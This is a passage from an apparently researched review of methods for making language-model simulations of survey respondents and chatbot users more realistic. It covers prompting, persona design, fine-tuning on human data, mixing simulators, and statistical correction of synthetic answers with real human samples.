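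Researchers have applied the same idea to written answers, calling it verbalized sampling. A typical prompt, printed in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), asks for several responses drawn at random from everything the model might say, each with an estimated probability. For the leaking kettle, this could produce a curt complaint and an angry one as well as the usual courteous letter. The method seems to need a large model. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that, on 46 of 100 tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced lists in which every probability was zero. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method about as good as asking for all the possible answers at once, so it may work because the model sees its earlier answers and avoids repeating them.

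### Randomness and individual differences

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature. At temperature T, if the model's internal scores for its two most likely answers differ by g, the odds between them are exp(g/T) to 1. Jang and colleagues found gaps above 14 on some of their tasks. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split between the two answers would need a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows at most 2, where the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. Maier and colleagues likewise saw little difference between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5.

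Jang and colleagues had more success by varying the order of the options and the wording of the question from one simulated respondent to the next, which cut the error on the Pew questions by 21%. This takes little extra work, but the added variety comes from the models' sensitivity to wording and option order, which is itself a fault. Real people's disagreements about climate change, for example, rarely come from the order in which a pollster listed the options.

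Some models have smaller gaps, so randomness does change their answers, but it can hide a fault instead of removing it. Suppose real people's views on two unrelated subjects have a correlation of 0.2, but simulated people's views have a correlation of 0.4 because the simulation ties both to party. If half of the variation in each simulated answer becomes random, the correlation falls to 0.2 and matches that of real people. But if the researcher asks the same simulated people again, their two sets of answers will have a correlation of only 0.5.

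Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found this in practice in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They used a US survey in which most participants had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. With Qwen3.8, an open model, they tried raising the temperature, adding life stories, and telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. These changes loosened the links between opinions, but mainly by making each persona's answers less stable. A simulated survey repeated after ten days would have shown about twice as much change of opinion as the real one.

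They then tried giving each persona lasting differences. A program randomly assigned it a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and some subjects on which it was more liberal or conservative than others in its party. Personas with less interest in politics departed from their party more often, as real people do. The researchers also raised the probability of each persona's most likely answers, and adjusted the results of every method to match human totals for each party.

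| Qwen3.8 respondents | Error in links between opinions | Consistency, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Usual remedies | 1.46–1.87 | 0.33–0.59 |
| Usual remedies, made more consistent | 2.24–2.54 | near human level |
| Lasting individual differences | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| A second sample of people | 1.10 | – |

The gains from the usual remedies disappeared once the researchers made those remedies consistent, but personas with lasting differences kept most of the improvement. Those differences are still invented, so a persona might disagree with its party on taxes when the real person with the same traits disagrees with it on climate. Such personas could improve a synthetic sample, but not a digital twin.

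GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest model in the study, improved less. It was tested in October 2026 and started with the most excess coherence. Its simulated people's opinions on unrelated subjects were 4.6 times as closely linked as real people's, and party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation. Unlike the open models, it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another. Even so, this result gives no reason to expect that newer models will fix excess coherence by themselves.

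### Building a varied group first

A model that writes many respondents at once can make them different from one another. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break reports that Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr compared three ways of generating respondents in their repeated survey about plant-based alternatives to meat. In the simplest, one prompt produced a whole batch. In the second, the model built respondents one after another. In the third, it wrote a diverse set of personas and then expanded them into a larger sample. The survey covered 123 variables, and the researchers measured how often each method's results passed checks for week-to-week consistency.

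The pass rate was 0.59 for single batches, 0.75 for the one-by-one method and 0.86 for diverse personas, close to the 0.87 for people. But average agreement with human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every synthetic condition. Demographic details and broad preferences were fairly stable, while opinions of products and the links between answers, which marketing teams often want to know, were less so. Writing the personas first makes the sample more reproducible, which is useful for comparing two versions of a questionnaire, but it does not make their opinions accurate.

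Another limit, described in NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, is that researchers choose the variety they add through the prompt, so it leaves out effects nobody foresaw. A kettle company can ask for impatient customers, confused customers and customers who hate the colour. It won't get a customer who returns the kettle because its whistle frightens the dog unless the model happens to generate one, and even then the company won't know how many such customers there are.

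### Faults a prompt can reach

A prompt can correct a fault when the fault is a visible habit and the researcher knows how common the habit should be. Message length, politeness and the share of "don't know" answers all qualify, although Zhou and colleagues' trial shows that correcting one habit can disturb another. Prompts can also correct variance compression in survey totals, because a model can often describe a wider range of opinion than its simulated people express. The result is then an estimate of the population's opinions, which a company could ask for directly without using personas.

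Excess coherence and the lack of individuality are much harder to fix. *Answering the persona, not the person* argues that models work from a few cues in the persona and apply them more consistently than real people do. Adding randomness mostly hides the problem until the same simulated people are questioned again, so a simple test of any remedy is to repeat the questions a week later. If the spread of answers looks human but each individual's answers keep changing, the remedy has only added noise.

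Excess knowledge is the least tested problem. Verasight's "don't know" instructions come closest to testing it, but they affect only whether a simulated person gives an opinion. A direct trial would tell the model that a persona does not know a particular fact, such as how long a shop accepts returns, and then count how often that fact appears in the persona's answers anyway.

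## Trials of training on human data and of correction with human samples

Prompting works around a model's tendencies without changing them. Researchers who can train a model have tried to change them by training it further on what real people wrote or answered. Another approach is to leave the model unchanged, ask a small number of real people the same questions, and use the differences between the real and simulated answers to correct the simulated result. Both approaches need human data, which many companies turned to simulation to avoid collecting, so it matters how much the data improves the results.

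### Training a model to be the user

If assistant tuning causes many of the faults, one remedy is to train a model to write the user's side of the conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built UserLM this way, training untuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o first summarised each user's aim in general terms. The models then learned to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the real user had stopped.

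The summary of the user's request has to be vague. In early trials, a model given a full description of the request mostly repeated it, while researchers could not steer a model given no description.

Naous and colleagues found that, after the same training, models that had started as assistants predicted real users' messages less well than models that had started untuned. They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one, with a perplexity of 27.3 compared with 18.5.

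The table compares the larger UserLM with GPT-4o, which had a prompt telling it to behave like a human user.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words between opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Words copied from the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Score (F1) for ending the conversation when the person did | 0.01 | 0.64 | – |
| Average probability that a person wrote the message, according to an AI detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
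| Stays in the user's role when asked for the answer to its own question | 39% | 94% | – |

The last row is one of the few tests related to excess knowledge. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, gave one in about six in ten cases.

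Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their evidence is mixed and covers only two pairs of models from 2024. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role in 80% of these tests, twice as often as GPT-4o, and was better at ending conversations. But GPT-4o's opening messages were more varied and copied less from the summary. A safer reading, which the τ-bench results support, is that making an assistant more capable does not reliably make it a better simulated user. Larger size did help the models trained as users, since UserLM-8B beat the 1-billion-parameter version on all six of the study's measures.

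The researchers then had the simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to a GPT-4o chatbot, ten times each. The chatbot scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The researchers describe the lower score as more realistic, but no people did these tasks, so the chatbot's score with real users is unknown. UserLM-8B also left out more of the information the chatbot needed and often added requirements of its own, such as a name for the program. Real users do both, but a small model can also do them by mistake.

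### Rewarding the right opinion

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to reproduce people's comments word for word. The imitations matched the tone of the real comments, but they were often too long and frequently took the opposite side from the real person.

HumanLM uses the same starting model with a different training signal:

1. The model receives a profile of a person and something they responded to, such as a news report.
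2. It describes one aspect of that person's state of mind: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating. For example, it might write that the person disagrees with a policy.
3. GPT-5-mini compares several such descriptions with the person's real comment and gives each one a score from 0 to 1.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring descriptions more likely.
5. The model also writes whole comments, reasoning about the person's state of mind first, and receives scores for those too.

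Scoring the aspects separately gives the model feedback on which ones it got wrong. A single score for the whole comment could be the same whether only the stance or only the emotion was wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, comments on political blogs, and emails. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each simulated response from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the real one.

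| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate the wording | 6.5 |
| No further training | 9.5 |
| Rewarded for whole responses only | 10.3 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

HumanLM was clearly the best of the four, but its score of 13 out of 100 shows how hard it is to guess what a particular person will say. The researchers also asked 111 people to respond to a Reddit post and then rate three simulated versions of their response. HumanLM's version got the highest rating in 41.4% of cases, and the other two models' versions did in 30.6% and 27.9%.

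### Why synthetic training data can mislead

Real comments are expensive to collect, so the HumanLM team first spent about a month trying, unsuccessfully, to train on comments written by models. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe training one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same method and amount of computation. The reward, which measured how similar the model's response was to the original, rose steadily on the synthetic data and barely moved on the real data. A developer who had only the synthetic data would have thought the method was working.

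Their explanation starts with how predictable synthetic and real comments are. They used Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either set, to calculate the probability of each response. Text written by GPT-4o-mini was about as probable as Qwen's own text, even though a different company made GPT-4o-mini. The probabilities of real comments were generally lower and varied much more. On a post asking whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives, the models agreed or disagreed for similar reasons, while some real people mocked the person who had posted it. Training on synthetic comments therefore mostly taught the model to write what it would already have written.

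This was one experiment with one kind of reward, and Wu and Khatua think synthetic data might still help if it came from varied prompts or was built from a small set of real comments. The result still shows why a simulator's success on simulated people is weak evidence of success on real ones.

### Learning from written criticism

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes DITTO, an open 8-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained with both scores and written criticism. A score alone doesn't show why a simulated customer was unconvincing. DITTO writes a reply, and GPT-5-nano scores it and explains what was wrong with it. DITTO then writes a second reply with the criticism in its prompt. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of both replies, so the model gradually learns to write the better version without the criticism.

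In one exercise, DITTO plays a seller who needs at least $17.30 from a buyer who can't pay that much. Early in training, the criticism was that the phrasing was "theatrical or lecture-like". Later, after the seller had begun proposing complicated bonus schemes, the advice was to make simpler offers.

Sun and colleagues tested DITTO on ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. DITTO averaged 0.726, compared with 0.533 for the model it started from, 0.678 for the same model trained on scores alone, and 0.663 for GPT-5.4. It beat GPT-5.4 on six of the ten tasks.

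That average is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because several of the tasks measure how well a model performs rather than how human it is. Three consist of questions with correct answers about who knows what in a story. The negotiation exercise gives credit for reaching the character's goal and for "warmth, trust, and clarity", so a model could raise its score by becoming more idealised.

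DITTO scored much higher than GPT-5.4 on both tasks that measure imitation of chatbot users (0.930 against 0.575, and 0.713 against 0.536). However, much of its training material for these tasks came from the same collections as the tests. All the criticism came from a language model, GPT-5-nano, so DITTO learned to meet that model's standard for sounding human.

One of the ten tasks tests excess knowledge directly. The model reads about a school pupil's misunderstanding in maths and must pick the wrong answer that this pupil would choose. DITTO got 56% right, up from 46% before training, while GPT-5.4 got 57%. Imitating a specific mistake remains difficult even when the prompt describes it.

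### Training on whole questionnaires

The methods so far produce messages, but training can also target survey answers, including the links between one person's answers. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained two copies of the same model on real survey data. The first copy learned how often people with a given background choose each answer. The second learned from complete questionnaires to predict each answer from the person's earlier ones, with the questions in random order. The second copy then generated 16 complete questionnaires per respondent, and the program set how often to use each one so that the overall percentages matched the first copy's estimates.

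Suppose, for example, that the second copy writes 100 completed questionnaires with two questions, whether the person is satisfied with life and whether they are happy. In 50 both answers are yes, in 30 both are no, in 10 only the first is yes, and in 10 only the second is yes. So 60% are satisfied and 60% are happy, but the first copy estimates 50% for both. The smallest adjustment that matches those estimates is to count the 50 yes-yes questionnaires as about 40 and the 30 no-no ones as about 40, and to leave each mixed group at about 10. The program never changes an answer within a questionnaire, so satisfied people are still mostly happy.

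Huang, Li and Shao measured the links between answers partly with Cronbach's alpha, a standard check on whether questions about the same attitude move together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k answers / variance of their total)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances and α is 0. If they always rise and fall together by the same amount, α is 1. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on European Social Survey questions about personal values in the hardest test, which used new questions in countries that the models had not seen. The first two columns use Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match.

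| Training | Error in single answers | Error in combinations | Error in α |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| One question at a time | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| Whole questionnaires, fixed order | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Both copies combined | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

Training on single questions reproduced the percentages giving each answer but not the way each person's answers fit together, while training on whole questionnaires did roughly the reverse. Combining the two kept most of the advantages of both and gave the lowest errors in combinations of answers and in α in all 12 of the study's comparisons, which included a survey of teachers and a second open model. With training data from only 1,000 people, the combined method's error in α was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on single questions. A company that already has a survey of moderate size could therefore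 use the combined method.

The "new" questions came from the same questionnaire as the old ones, so the evidence is in this respect narrower than for other methods and doesn't show that the method would work for opinions on an unfamiliar product. The researchers also tried a commercial use, setting a price and stock level from 294 people's questionnaires and testing the decision on 97 others. Their method made the most profit, but its lead over the fixed-order version was small enough to be due to chance.

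### Trained simulators on an unfamiliar task

The specialised models did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tested four of them on τ-bench, the customer-service test. On the User-Sim Index, where groups of people score 92.7 against each other and the best general-purpose model scored 76.0, the results were:

| Model | What it was trained to imitate | Index |
|---|---|---|
| CoSER-8B | Characters in novels | 67.2 |
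| UserLM-8B | People writing to a chatbot | 62.0 |
| HumanLike-7B | Human-like conversation | 59.8 |
| HumanLM (opinion version) | People commenting on Reddit | 46.9 |

Most of the general-purpose models scored higher than all four simulators. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent, and it sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. The GPT-5.2 chatbot succeeded less often with the four simulators than with people, but more often with most general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the four simulators' difficulty in following the complicated instructions rather than to greater realism. Their explanation weakens the argument that GPT-4o's lower score with UserLM must be the more realistic one.

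The four models' small size and the subject of their training data probably both contributed. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none had been trained on conversations in which customers followed a written goal. Zhou and colleagues did not train on their own τ-bench conversations because they needed them for testing. By contrast, the simulated clothes shopper that Google fine-tuned on real shopping conversations was closer to people than the prompted version. On WildChat conversations, HumanLM and UserLM were about as close to real users as the best commercial models. Training on human data thus seems to help most when the data come from the kind of conversation the model has to imitate.

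### Mixing simulators with different habits

A developer who can't train a model can still combine several. Mehri and colleagues tested pairs of models on the coding and writing conversations from WildChat, choosing one of the two at random to play the user in each conversation. Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a mixture can't be further from real users than its two models are on average, so the useful comparison is with the better model.

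| Pair | Coding, better one alone | Coding, mixed | Writing, better one alone | Writing, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| gpt-oss-120b and UserLM | 0.343 | 0.309 | 0.411 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

Mixing two simulators helps when each produces behaviour that the other misses. Gemma and Claude Haiku behave alike, so mixing them gave a worse result than using the stronger one alone. Even the successful mixtures remained much further from real users than real users are from each other. Mixing takes almost no extra work, but a developer needs real conversations to find out which pairs complement each other.

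### Whether a realistic user trains a better assistant

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, and the final test of that training is whether real people prefer the result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, from May 2026, reports a controlled experiment. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, by having each talk to a different simulated user while other models scored the conversations. One simulated user was Qwen2.5-14B prompted to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat.

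In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two assistants side by side. They worked in at least five steps, and at each step they chose the better reply without knowing which assistant had produced it.

- **Trained with the prompted user, against the original assistant:** people preferred it 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.
- **Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the original assistant:** 58.1%, with a plausible range from 54.3% to 61.8%.
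- **Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the one trained with the prompted user:** 57.3%.

The realistic simulated user produced a better assistant, though people still preferred the alternative in about 40% of cases. Some found the improved assistant too long-winded when they wanted a short text.

Automatic scores during training would not have shown the difference between the two assistants. When tested with the prompted user, the assistant trained with that user scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7. When tested with the fine-tuned user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. An assistant trained only with cooperative users learns to please them and then struggles with others. Testing it with a simulator it was not trained with is an easy way to detect this.

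Automatic tests on 1,024 held-out tasks from real conversations gave similar results. Assistants trained with prompted users beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. This rose to 59.9% when the conversations started with a real person's first message, and to 61.3% when the simulated users had varied personas. Training with the fine-tuned user gave 68.4%. A 32-billion-parameter version of the fine-tuned user raised this to 75.0%, but larger prompted users brought no significant gain. The benefit was greatest in creative writing and not statistically significant in maths and coding, where the assistant's ability matters more than how it deals with the user. The assistants were small and the human participants did only writing tasks, so the gain may differ for commercial chatbots.

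### Correcting a synthetic average with real people

Some researchers accept that synthetic answers are biased and measure the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general way to do this for any machine-learning predictions. The method extends the difference estimator from survey statistics.

Suppose a kettle company has profiles of 10,000 people who represent its market, and builds a digital twin for each one. It also asks 500 real people from the same population whether they would buy a new kettle, and builds their twins in the same way. The corrected estimate is

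average of the 10,000 twins + average of (person's answer − own twin's answer) among the 500

If 70% of the 10,000 twins say yes, along with 58% of the 500 people and 69% of those people's own twins, the estimate is

0.70 + (0.58 − 0.69) = 0.59

The twins overstate demand by 11 points, and the correction removes the error. The sum can also be written as 0.58 + (0.70 − 0.69), so nearly all of the answer comes from the real people. The twins raise the estimate by only one point, because the 500 people have slightly less promising profiles than the market as a whole.

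For the same reason, a strong bias does no harm. If the model's bias made both groups of twins say yes 20 points more often, the two increases would cancel out.

### How little weak twins add

The corrected estimate is unbiased but can still be imprecise, because the correction has its own chance error. With very many twins, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the person-minus-twin differences divided by the number of people. If the twins poorly predict the answers of the people they simulate, these differences vary more than the people's answers do.

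In the test on 14,000 Europeans, the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash's synthetic respondents had a correlation of about 0.28 with those of the people they were matched to. At that correlation, the kettle company's estimate has a margin of error of about 5.1 points if it combines the 10,000 synthetic answers with those of the 500 people, and 4.3 points if it uses only the people's answers. If twins' answers are as spread out as people's, the full correction reduces the margin of error only when the correlation is above 0.5.

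*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the predictions a weight, λ. For an average, the estimate becomes

average of the people + λ × (average of all the twins − average of the people's own twins)

With λ at 0, the company ignores the twins, and with λ at 1 it applies the full correction. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. The company can therefore choose the λ that gives the smallest variance.

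Let r be the correlation between people and their twins, and let s_Y and s_f be the standard deviations of the people's and the twins' answers. With unlimited twins, the variance of the estimate is

(s_Y² − 2λ·r·s_Y·s_f + λ²·s_f²) / n

where n is the number of people. This is smallest when λ = r·s_Y/s_f, and it then equals (1 − r²)·s_Y²/n. The twins reduce the variance by the factor 1 − r², so n people count as n/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.28, 500 people count as 500/0.9216, or about 543.

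| Correlation between people and their twins | What 500 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 521 |
| 0.28 | 543 |
| 0.50 | 667 |
| 0.70 | 980 |
| 0.90 | 2,632 |

In the kettle example, the best weight is about 0.30, the estimate is 58.3% and the margin of error falls from 4.3 points to about 4.2. The twins reduce the margin of error as much as 43 extra interviews would. GPT-4.1 twins built from 500 earlier answers, with an average correlation of about 0.2, would be equivalent to about 20. The correlation would have to reach 0.71 to double the effective size of the human sample.

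The formula doesn't include the twins' bias, and the weight adjusts for a spread that is too narrow. Idealisation and variance compression, which can ruin an uncorrected synthetic sample, therefore hardly matter here. How well the twins reflect differences between people matters much more, and that is what they do worst. Prompts that only make the averages more accurate would not help.

### Conditions for the correction

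The guarantee depends on several conditions, some of which a company could easily break:

- **The same population.** The people and the larger set of profiles must be random draws from the same population. If the 500 are volunteers from an online panel, the method corrects the twins towards such volunteers. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the two groups differ, but only if the researcher knows enough about how.
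- **Real profiles.** A language model can't invent the 10,000 profiles, because the average of their twins would then describe an invented market.
- **Independent predictions.** The researcher must not adjust the prompt by looking at the 500 answers and then use the same answers for the correction. The twins would fit those people unusually well, and the measured bias would be too small.
- **One procedure.** Both groups of twins need the same model, prompt and settings. If the company behind the model updates it between the two runs, the bias measured in one run may not apply to the other.

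The correction also makes the result agree with people's survey answers, which may differ from what they do. If people exaggerate their interest in buying a kettle, the corrected figure will also be too high.

Each question needs its own human answers, and so does each group that the company wants to describe separately. If only 50 of the 500 people are over 70, the estimate for that group is about as precise as one from 54 human answers alone, at a correlation of 0.28. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide versions for medians and regression coefficients as well as averages, so researchers can also correct estimates of how traits relate to opinions. None of these versions removes invented details from written answers.

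Social scientists have adopted the idea of combining human and simulated data. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), call a study with both kinds of participants a mixed subjects design, and treat the model's answers as "potentially informative observations". Because the answers may not be informative, a researcher can measure r in a small pilot with real people and drop the twins if it is close to zero.

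### Matching the check to the use

A synthetic sample can pass one test and fail another, so a researcher has to decide which tests matter before using it. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) gives a separate check for each kind of intended use.

| Intended use | Kind of validity | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting or filling in individual people's answers | Predictive | Each person's answer with the synthetic answer for the same profile |
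| Showing how opinion is spread | Distributional | Averages, standard deviations and the whole range of answers |
| Studying groups or the causes of opinions | Substantive | The same analysis, such as a regression or a comparison of age groups, on both sets of answers |

They avoid combining the three into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary and a good result on one could hide a bad result on another. The User-Sim Index has the same weakness.

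The researchers applied the checks to a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about attitudes to AI. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered as the real participants. Claude had the smallest errors for individual people, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better. On general attitudes, some models put age and education groups in roughly the right order but got the level of support wrong. Simulated answers like these might help a researcher guess which groups are more positive about AI, but not how many people are positive. All four models had particular trouble with attitudes to specific uses of AI at work.

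Conventional prediction programs, trained on other participants' answers, gave the best individual predictions and nearly correct averages. But their predictions varied much less than people's answers did, so they did poorly on the distributional check.

Correcting the twins' average with a human sample removes any error in that average, so only the correlation part of the predictive check is needed. That correlation, between people and their twins, determines how much the twins contribute. If a company uses the twins without a human sample, the error remains and is the first thing to check.

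Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting simulated users' behaviour, the chatbot's success rate and the ratings separately. Developers can use simulators to compare many chatbots, then have people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each subject. If the ranking of the chatbots changes when people take over, the simulator was not good enough for choosing between them, even if its messages looked natural. Developers should also test a simulator on different human conversations from the ones they used to improve it.
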